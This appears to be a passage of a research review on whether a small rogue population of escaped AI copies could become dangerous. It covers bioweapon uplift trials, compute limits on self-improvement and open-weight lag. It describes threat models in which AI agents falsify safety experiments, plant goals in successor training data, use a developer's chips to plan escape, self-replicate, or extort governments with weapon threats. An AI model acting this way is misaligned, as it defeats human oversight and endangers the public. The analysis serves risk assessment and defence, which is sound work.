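Four controlled studies published in 2026 tested how much AI helps people with little training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a real laboratory, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Scale Labs, 2026) tested them on computer-based work. The other two studies compared written attack plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study for Amazon, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports the AI company Reflection's test of its own model, Beam.

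| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices worked alone for eight weeks on harmless tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half had AI and the internet, and half had only the internet. | 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant. |
| Scale Labs | Novices did biology tasks on a computer, with or without AI. | The AI group was 4.16 times as accurate. It beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. |
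| Gupta and colleagues | People with basic technical education planned attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, with AI or with a search engine. | The researchers confirmed a material benefit from AI only for radiological weapons. |
| Reflection | A small group of novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, with either Beam or Kimi K3, a rival model. | No statistically significant difference. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. |

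The laboratory trial is the closest to the real problem. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions, but nobody to guide them. The AI group's models ran without the usual safety filters, so refusals did not limit the help they gave. That group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

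These results are surprising given how well the models do on written tests. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR notes in an article about the laboratory trial. The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and find hard to write down.

Bad advice was at least part of the reason. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one of the tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many had also asked for the wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people had tried an approach that could have worked,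 so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors that misled people in 2025, so a repeat of the trial with current models could find a larger benefit.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people have always overrated this barrier. They say that basic techniques take days or weeks to learn and carrying out a whole procedure takes weeks or months, while diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years. They think the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills. Their argument rests mainly on their own laboratory experience, and the 2025 trial is some evidence against it, because more than 93% of people in both groups failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks.

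The two planning studies support narrower conclusions. Gupta and colleagues confirmed a benefit only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material and are much less suited to killing millions than a contagious disease is. Reflection compared its model, Beam, with another AI model, Kimi K3, so its trial could show at most that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers.

Even a large benefit in the laboratory might not raise the risk proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They presumably expected other obstacles, such as a shortage of people who want to cause one, to limit the increase.

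### When the AI is the expert

All four trials measured how much AI helps a person who is in charge. In a rogue population the AI would be in charge, so the weaknesses of novices would matter less. Scale Labs found that models working alone often outperformed novices who had help from the same kind of models, because the novices did not get the models' best answers.

AI systems are also taking over more of the work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that do some biological design work on their own, and early cases of AI directing experiments while people do the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe systems that have run laboratory robots through routine procedures. One of OpenAI's newest safety tests measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can complete by itself on harmless organisms (Turner 2026, *Biosecurity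 Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

None of the four trials tested an AI system directing trained laboratory workers, the arrangement a rogue population would most likely need. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training in biology to benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. They also think organised groups can do more than individuals with the same information, because groups can pool skills and equipment. Trials with novices may therefore understate what a rogue population could do with skilled help, but they do not show whether it could get that help unnoticed.

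### What defenders can do

Defenders can't guarantee that they will stop every attempt. Suppose they stop 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But a small population can make fewer attempts than a large one, and better-funded defenders can stop a higher share of them, so the chance of a success depends partly on relative power. A later section gives formulas for defending many targets.

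Much of the protection comes before an attack. DNA synthesis turns a digital design into physical material, and Chan and colleagues call it a critical control point. They warn that AI-assisted design is straining the screening of orders, because many screening systems look for similarities to known hazards. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so customers would not own the machines.

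*No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (ScholarPeer, 2026) proposes nine layers of defence, because different attackers call for different measures. Cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but governments mostly have to deter a state. A rogue AI population would not quite match either case. Defenders could not cut it off from information that its own models contain, but they could cut it off from materials, since it would need outside suppliers as a lone attacker does. Deterring it would be hard because it has no territory or citizens to threaten, although it might care about losing its copies.

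Other defences work after an attack has begun. Early detection gives people time to respond. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public within about a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, and researchers used AI models to develop vaccines and treatments faster during that pandemic, according to Chan and colleagues. A year is a long time if a disease spreads quickly and kills a large share of the people it infects. Protective equipment can provide some protection in the meantime, because a good mask works even against an unidentified airborne disease.

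Defenders who fail to stop a biological attack may still prevent a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that each infected person infects three others, so the outbreak grows quickly. If masks, cleaner air and isolation prevent 70% of those infections, each person infects only 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 others, and the outbreak shrinks.

This weakens the claim that a rogue population with weapons ability is dangerous whatever the defenders have. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability ends once technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop the weapon from causing unacceptable damage, though for nuclear explosions that may never happen. In the notation used earlier, a population is dangerous when its ability c reaches the threshold c*, which on the absolute view is fixed. For biological weapons it would be more accurate to write

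c ≥ c*(B)

where B is the strength of the defences against biological attack, and c* rises as B rises.

However, B is different from the defenders' total power, D. A rich world with many datacentres but no stock of masks could be vulnerable to a population with 0.001% of world power, while a poorer world that had prepared could be much safer. Extra wealth and computing power help only if somebody turns them into suitable defences in time. The weapons argument therefore gives a good reason not to rely on a population's share of world power alone, though it does not establish a threshold that holds against any possible defence.

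### Whether a rogue population would attack

Bostrom argues that if millions of people could destroy a city, a few of them would want to. Copies of one AI model vary less than people do because they share the same training, so ten thousand copies may be less likely than ten thousand people to include one that wants a catastrophe. But if one copy did want it, many of the others might help.

A rogue population also has practical reasons for restraint. It depends on people to run the power stations and chip factories that supply it, so if it killed most of humanity, its hardware would eventually stop working. A failed attack would also show governments how dangerous the population was, and they would probably put far more effort into shutting it down.

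This argument is more convincing for extinction than for smaller catastrophes. Sotala's threshold for a catastrophic risk is ten million deaths, about 0.1% of the world's population. Power stations and chip factories kept running while Covid-19 killed millions of people. A rogue AI population could therefore cause a catastrophe without losing the industry it depends on.

A rogue AI population could also benefit from a weapon without using it. If it could credibly threaten an attack, it might demand money or computing power, or insist that governments leave it alone. The threat would be less credible if carrying it out would also destroy the population, but nuclear-armed states have relied on threats of that kind for decades. A successful threat would give a few copies influence well beyond their share of world power.

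An AI system may not need to survive to achieve its goal. A person could release one with instructions to do as much damage as possible, and it might keep following them after nobody could call it back. An AI system might also care about finishing one task but not about what happened to it afterwards. Sotala describes how AI systems might also act despite a low chance of success because they expect a more capable rival to reduce that chance further. If so, a population falling behind the defenders might become more willing to take risks, even as its power to do most kinds of harm declined.

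A rogue AI population may not always depend on people. Solar panels could power a few datacentres for years with little attention, and the population could stockpile spare parts. Replacing worn-out chips is much harder because it requires a long chain of mines, chemical plants and factories. Capable robots could eventually run that chain without people, and the population would then lose its practical reason for restraint. But a population with its own robots, power stations and chip factories would control substantial industry. It would no longer be small, and might well be dangerous on the relative view too.

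## Autonomous AI research: whether skill is enough without compute

A rogue population that could do AI research without human help might not stay weak. It could improve its own models, use the better models to do better research, and repeat this until it outgrew its initial limits. Research ability would then be an absolute threshold, because a population that had it would eventually become dangerous however few chips it started with. The main objection is that AI research takes computing power as well as skill, and a small population would have few chips.

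### Two thresholds and the threats behind them

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds from a workshop with 20 participants. A developer reaches Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. It meets this test if giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The threat is that agents inside the company might falsify safety experiments, plant dangerous goals in the data for later models, or use the company's chips for their own projects, such as working out how to escape.

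AI agents cross Threshold Two once they can improve to "catastrophic capabilities" within about a year, with little compute and little human assistance. Catastrophic capabilities are enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people, and little assistance means help from a handful of people with generic technical skills. Governments and safety researchers might be unable to keep up with such fast progress. The capabilities might also spread through theft, or because agents escaped by copying themselves elsewhere and kept improving. Clymer and colleagues compare escaped agents to "ticking time bombs" that might become extremely dangerous only after months or years.

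Clymer and colleagues define "little compute" generously, as anything under 100 times what frontier developers use for training at the time. An AI system that needed 50 times as much compute as those developers would still cross Threshold Two, although no small rogue population could obtain that much. The limit also rises whenever frontier developers use more compute, so the threshold is partly relative. Clymer and colleagues call rapid self-improvement speculative and accept that AI may never cross this threshold.

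Rogue agents inside a developer could use its chips, so a shortage of compute is mainly a problem for an escaped population.

### What research progress needs

A researcher, human or AI, starts with a problem and an idea for solving it. The researcher then designs an experiment, writes the code and runs it, which often means training a small model, and judges whether the result is a real improvement or noise. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so it usually needs further tests at greater scale. Finally, the developer trains a new model that includes the improvement, and that model can help with the next round of research.

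An AI population doing this work would need compute to run the AI researchers, carry out their experiments and train each successor. Experiments can take most of that compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

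Economists describe the trade-off between labour and equipment with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies a standard one to AI research. With equal weight on the two inputs, it is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is experimental compute and L is research labour. All three are set to 1 for a leading laboratory. ρ (rho) measures how well labour and compute can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are fully interchangeable. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes Y = √(K × L), so extra labour always helps, but each addition helps less than the last. Below 0, limited compute caps progress, however much labour is added. Many papers instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), where values above 1 mean the inputs are substitutes and values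 below 1 mean they are complements.

Suppose a rogue population has the same skill as the laboratory but one thousandth of its experimental compute, so K = 0.001. Assume at first that it somehow has as much research labour as the laboratory, so L = 1.

| ρ | σ | Pace with the laboratory's labour | Highest pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 27% of the laboratory's | No ceiling |
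| 0 | 1 | 3.2% | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.8% | 102% |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 0.49% | 0.57% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.20% | 0.20% |

The population would need just under four years to make a year's worth of the laboratory's progress at ρ = 0.5, but about 200 years at ρ = −0.4, where even unlimited labour would barely help. The last column is especially sensitive to ρ. A population with unlimited labour could match the laboratory at ρ = −0.1 but would reach only about 3% of the laboratory's pace at ρ = −0.2.

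The assumption about labour is too favourable to the rogue population, though, because AI researchers also run on chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models the number of AI researchers as the effective compute available to run them divided by the compute each one needs. With the same software and a thousandth of the chips, the population could run only about a thousandth as many researchers. If K and L are both 0.001, Y is also 0.001 for any ρ, so the population would take 1,000 days to make one day's progress at Y = 1.

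Substituting labour for compute therefore matters only if the population has an unusually large amount of labour relative to its compute for experiments. That could happen if it ran copies on millions of hijacked household devices that were good enough for inference but too slow or too poorly connected for training experiments.

A small research effort may also be more productive than its size suggests, because large teams duplicate work. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising research effort to a power, λ, of 1 or less, as does *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). With an illustrative λ of 0.5, a thousandth of the effort would produce about 3% of the progress, which is still slow but about 30 times the 0.1% it would produce if λ were 1.

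### How well skill can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from researchers to compute between 2014 and 2024, as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. When they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

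They don't claim to know which version is right, and their data are limited to 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, applying a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024 to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training in that same year. The two sources may define research and training compute differently, but a gap that large makes it hard to rely much on either value of σ.

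Forethought reports that estimates from other industries put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, but thinks −0.2 to 0 is the most likely range for AI research. Most of those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, not a thousand, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a researcher can run more of them on the same chips. If near-frontier experiments were essential, progress should have slowed over the past decade as they became scarcer, but it didn't.

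Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help large models more than small ones. A rogue population with few chips would struggle to discover or test such changes, which is a reason to expect a tighter limit on its research.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) directly measured how much experimental compute good judgement can save. They set eight open-ended AI research tasks, in areas such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. This agent was the same in every run. Each run was limited to 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task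 as the standard.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of the compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

More thinking may also reduce the need for experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval included no gain, and its costs rose by 53%. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, and the models closed about half the gap between the error of a simple guess and the lowest error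 that random variation allows.

The tasks were easier than frontier research because each needed only one chip and gave quick, clear scores. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models roughly halved, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the human experts' submissions did either, which weakens this as evidence against AI's research ability.

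TasteVal also gives the researcher a problem to work on, whereas a rogue population would have to choose its own. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related kind of judgement by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and other human researchers agree an estimated 77% of the time.

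### Whether improvement would feed on itself

A slow start would matter less if each improvement sped up the next. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion when it happens without additional chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI research by AI could overcome diminishing returns, the tendency of each improvement to take more effort than the last. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth.

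One requirement is that software efficiency more than doubles each time total research effort doubles, so that each round of progress supplies more than enough extra AI labour for the next. Tadepalli collects central estimates of the number of doublings in efficiency per doubling of effort, including 0.83 from computer chess, 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. Any value above 1 meets the requirement. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

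He adds a second requirement that AI must also take over new kinds of research task quickly enough, or the remaining human work will slow down the research. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it is of little use for predicting the progress of a population whose main problem is a shortage of chips.

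Cunningham and colleagues are more doubtful that AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They calculate that it would do so if each one-point rise on a general index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the current figure at 9%, though they think it has been increasing. Forethought takes compute limits into account and gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will produce at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year.

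These estimates disagree partly because the evidence is poor. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. A single input can also change a forecast substantially. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into an existing forecasting model, and the share of simulations in which improving research judgement alone caused runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues and that untested kinds of judgement improve just as quickly.

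The best theoretical support for an absolute threshold comes from Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the one for a disease:

R_AI = χa / σ_h

Here a is how much a gain in AI ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives development and reaches the next model, and σ_h is how quickly further progress gets harder. (Burtsev writes σ; the h distinguishes it from the elasticity.) If R_AI is above 1, gains amplify from one generation to the next. The formula doesn't include the amount of compute, so a tiny population could in principle be self-amplifying.

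Compute still affects how fast the gains amplify. In Burtsev's model, a population with a thousandth of the laboratory's research throughput could take up to a thousand times as long to double a gain. The gap would be smaller if the time needed to build each new AI model already limited the laboratory's pace, since extra compute would then help it less. Fewer chips could also lower χ, because the population might discover improvements that it lacked the compute to build into a successor.

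### Keeping up with the defenders

A rogue population that improves itself may still not gain on its opponents, who can use the same kind of model for their own AI research. Opus 5.5's factor of 2.3 is its advantage over human experts who design experiments without AI help. A rogue copy would have no such advantage over a laboratory that also used Opus 5.5.

The TasteVal trend gives a rough idea of the lead a rogue population would need. A thousandfold shortage of experimental compute is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If efficiency doubles every three months, the population's research judgement would have to be about 30 months ahead of the laboratory's to cancel that shortage. If the population instead kept the model it escaped with for a year, the laboratory's models would double in efficiency four times, and the effective gap would grow from 1,000-fold to 16,000-fold. Both estimates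 assume that the trend lasts and applies to frontier research.

A rogue population could improve by reading published papers and switching to better open-weight models as people released them, without having to make every improvement itself. Burtsev shows that sharing improvements can make a group of researchers self-amplifying even if none of them would be alone. A rogue population could benefit from this sharing without contributing, which might keep its skill a steady distance behind the public frontier.

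A population can also cross the weapons threshold while its relative power falls. If its general ability doubles over two years and the defenders' increases 16-fold, its relative power falls to an eighth of what it was, but it may have learned to make a weapon that nobody has prepared for.

The defenders' lead also depends on whether they keep doing research. If every developer stopped for ten years, a population working at 0.1% of a leading laboratory's pace would make less than four days' worth of the laboratory's progress, and one working at 3% would make nearly four months' worth. Even a pause this long would not let either population catch up, unless it gained a lot more compute in the meantime.

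### A discovery that makes compute matter less

The production function describes steady progress, but a single discovery could let a few chips do work that now takes many. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. That reduction took work across the whole field, but nothing rules out one idea with a similar effect. Burtsev also allows that a major scientific advance could open up new room for improvement after an older approach has run out.

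A rogue population with 1,000 chips could match defenders with 1 million if it alone knew a method that cut the compute needed for any AI work by a factor of 1,000. Once the defenders learned the method too, their chips could do work that would have taken a billion chips before, and the population could again do only 0.1% as much as the defenders.

The danger therefore depends on how long the secret lasts and what the population does in the meantime. It could use its temporary advantage to break into datacentres or earn money for more chips, and it might keep that computing power after everyone else caught up. It might also develop a weapon that the defenders' extra computing power could not stop. Defenders who didn't know about the discovery would probably underestimate the population, because they would judge it by how many chips it had.

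A small population is unlikely to make such a discovery first. If the chance of success is proportional to research progress, a population working at 0.1% of one laboratory's pace has about a 0.1% chance of beating it, and one working at 3% of the pace has about a 3% chance. Competition from other laboratories would lower both figures. A theoretical insight might need few experiments, which would help a population short of chips, but the population would still have far fewer AI researchers than the laboratory.

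The defenders are more likely to find the method, and they might publish it or fail to keep it secret. A rogue population could then do far more with its existing chips, even if it could not do research itself.

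## The case for measuring danger by share of world resources

Whether a rogue population could build a dangerous weapon or improve itself quickly depends partly on its opponents: how well they have prepared, and how fast their own research moves. On the relative view, the defenders' much larger resources are the main reason to expect a small population to stay weak. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

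1. Defenders hold most of the world's compute and the best models.
2. Defenders can use any strategy that a rogue population uses to gain influence.
3. The defenders' AI systems work for them.
4. Defenders put those systems to use in time.
5. A rogue population with a small share of world power therefore stays contained.

The conclusion is only that defenders can contain a rogue population, which might survive for years as a nuisance, and not that they can eliminate it. The defenders' initial lead makes the ratio R/D small, and they keep it from rising by copying the population's strategies. But the chips and models that defenders own add to D only if the defenders control them and these are running when an attack comes.

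### How much a rogue population could hold

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that AI systems able to copy themselves, hide and adapt would be past a point of no return. Segerie expected their number to level off, but thought that removing them all would cost far too much, since they could spread again from any place where they survived. Copies that survived better would multiply more, and Segerie put the chance that this would start a gradual and irreversible loss of control at 60%.

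In the discussion that followed on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter agreed that rogue AI systems of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down fully, even with a concerted global effort. But the commenter explicitly did not claim that these systems could get 5% or more of the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI, or enough to rival a well-funded lawful organisation. The commenter thought the world could probably deny them most of the supply, and that their position would get worse as manufacturers and governments took more care over where new chips went. Others added that a bigger population is easier to detect, and that it would have to improve as fast as the leading developers with far less compute while hiding from everyone.

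These are informed opinions from 2024. The 5% is a level that one person declined to predict, not an estimate, and a later section compares it with figures for the world's compute. Segerie and the commenter could both be right about persistence, but they differ on whether a population that persists will also gain power. That depends on whether it improves faster than the defenders. Natural selection among the copies doesn't guarantee faster improvement, because defenders also keep whatever works and can change their methods deliberately.

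### Why a lead can last while abilities spread

An ability can spread to almost everyone while the biggest spenders stay ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain this with two effects of falling training costs in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Costs fall because chips get cheaper and algorithms need less computing. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

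The *access effect* is that more people can afford to train a model of any given quality. The *performance effect* is that everyone gets a better model for the same money. Large investors therefore tend to reach a new ability first and to have even better models by the time smaller investors reach it.

To use invented numbers, suppose that efficiency rises tenfold every two years, a large developer always spends 1,000 times as much on training as a rogue population does, and some hazardous ability takes 1,000 units of effective compute.

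| Year | Developer's effective compute | Rogue population's effective compute | Rogue as a share of the developer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2028 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 2030 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 2032 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The developer has the ability in 2026, and the rogue population gets it in 2032. The population becomes dangerous in 2032 on the absolute view, but is no more dangerous than it was in 2026 on the relative view. Which view is right depends on whether someone with a million units of resources can stop someone with a thousand from using the ability.

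Large investors can often counter attacks by weaker models. Pilz and colleagues suggest that they could use their own, better models to detect and block these attacks. Even if the models were equally good, large investors could run more copies, or faster ones. In contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as financial trading or a court case, a small advantage in performance may be enough to win.

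But the lead is worth less for some tasks. Classifiers could identify handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so more compute now adds almost no accuracy and latecomers catch up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Other abilities may favour the attacker at any level of capability, since even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had designed.

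The analysis also makes three simplifying assumptions. The first is that everyone's spending stays constant, but the largest developers have increased theirs, which widens their lead. The second is that everyone benefits equally from gains in efficiency, although a developer that kept its own discoveries secret would be further ahead. The third is that everyone uses only the models they train themselves. Open-weight releases break that assumption, since the rogue population in the example could use the ability as soon as somebody published a model that had it, instead of waiting until 2032.

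### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models were about three months behind the best public models at the start of December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). A publicly available proprietary model had first reached the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on an index of general ability 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

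The measured lag of open models varies with the test. Epoch AI used a different general index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and found a longer lag on the private ones, whose questions developers can't see. This may be because some developers train their models towards the public tests. That training may not help a rogue population, which would face problems that are on no test.

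The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured hacking ability separately, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks with no one defending them. One simulated attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* studied the next version, GLM-5.3.

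| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
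| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

A lag of this size reduces a rogue population's power much less than a shortage of chips does. If the work a model gets out of each chip doubles every three months, the rate TasteVal found for one research skill, a population using three-month-old models would have half the power it would have with the newest ones. With six-month-old models, it would have a quarter. If it also had a thousandth of the defenders' chips, the chip shortage would account for nearly all of the gap. The first premise therefore rests mostly on compute. Having the best models adds a little to the defenders' advantage, and would add less if open-weight releases caught up further.

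These figures also compare open-weight models with the best models sold to the public. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lead of a company like OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore probably longer than 93 days, while a hospital that uses no AI for its security has no lead.

### Using the lag to prepare

The lag still matters a great deal for timing, because it gives defenders warning of what a rogue population will soon be able to do. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available. If B is the length of the buffer,

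B = t_spread − t_warning

and if defenders need a time P to prepare, they are exposed for P − B whenever P is longer than B. Suppose that water companies need nine months to replace vulnerable software, and that their first warning is a new frontier model whose abilities appear in an open-weight model three months later. They are then exposed for six months. Toner recommends lengthening the buffer at both ends. Forecasting the ability four months before the frontier model appeared and delaying the open-weight release by two months would bring the exposure down to zero.

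Real delays have been shorter than that. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A two-week delay would still leave the water companies exposed for about five and a half months.

Toner's reason for preferring adaptation to permanent restrictions is directly relevant to absolute thresholds. She distinguishes policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed level of ability. The frontier always needs enormous datacentres, which governments can find. A fixed ability gets cheaper each year, and she thinks one that first needs a world-class computing cluster often needs only a good gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that tried to keep a fixed ability out of everyone's hands would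 have to watch more and more people, with less and less success. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case about a year earlier, defining adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given ability at a given level of spread.

If adaptation works, a rogue population can cross a fixed threshold without becoming dangerous, because the world will have changed by then. Toner warns that the buffer might be too short, or that several threats might arrive at once. She adds that there would be no buffer at all if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. She limits her argument to misuse by people and says she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems more capable than humans.

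Her argument probably extends to a small rogue population running open-weight models, since defenders can download and study the same models. It doesn't extend to copies of an unreleased model that escaped from its developer, because those copies could be more capable than anything most defenders had seen, and the buffer would then be zero or negative.

### Whether defenders can copy the strategy

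A lead in resources could disappear if a rogue population had ways of gaining power that its opponents lacked. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers this possibility in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that they can decide later how to use the influence, as they can with money.

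The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

Christiano applies this to a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. He divides the humans into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group competes as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry all 100 competitors expect the same influence, and humans together expect 99% of it.

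The strategy-stealing argument is about averages. An expected share of 1% could mean that the AI is certain to have 1% of the influence, or that it has a 1% chance of getting all of it. People who wanted to avoid a catastrophe would be far more worried by the second case. So strategy-stealing alone doesn't show that a population with 1% of the world's power is contained, only that its expected share shouldn't grow.

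Christiano considers the assumption a plausible but unproven default, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The table gives the ones that matter most for a rogue population, with a possible reply to each.

| How copying could fail | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| **Alignment is hard.** If people can't make capable AI do what they want, building more of it doesn't give them more influence. Christiano considers this the most important failure. | Defenders can check much of the work, such as a repair to faulty software, so they can get some use out of AI they don't fully trust. |
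| **Humans are fragile.** An AI could threaten people with disease or the loss of their food supply, and they could not threaten it in the same way. | The AI is fragile too. It needs chips and electricity, which people mostly control. |
| **Persuasion.** An AI could change what people want, and therefore what their own AI systems do for them. | People could use AI systems to screen messages and warn them about manipulation, if those systems are reliable. |
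| **Recklessness.** An AI that minds ruin less than people do can take risks that they would refuse. | Preparation makes the gambles less likely to pay off. |
| **Coordination.** AI systems with simple, similar goals may cooperate more easily than people do. | Rival governments don't have to agree about much else to agree on removing a rogue population. |
| **Other priorities.** People spend most of what they have on living, while an AI could spend everything on gaining influence. | People can spend far more in an emergency, as they do in wars. |

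Some of his other entries, such as the drift of human values across generations, concern the very long run and are less relevant to whether a population stays contained over a few years.

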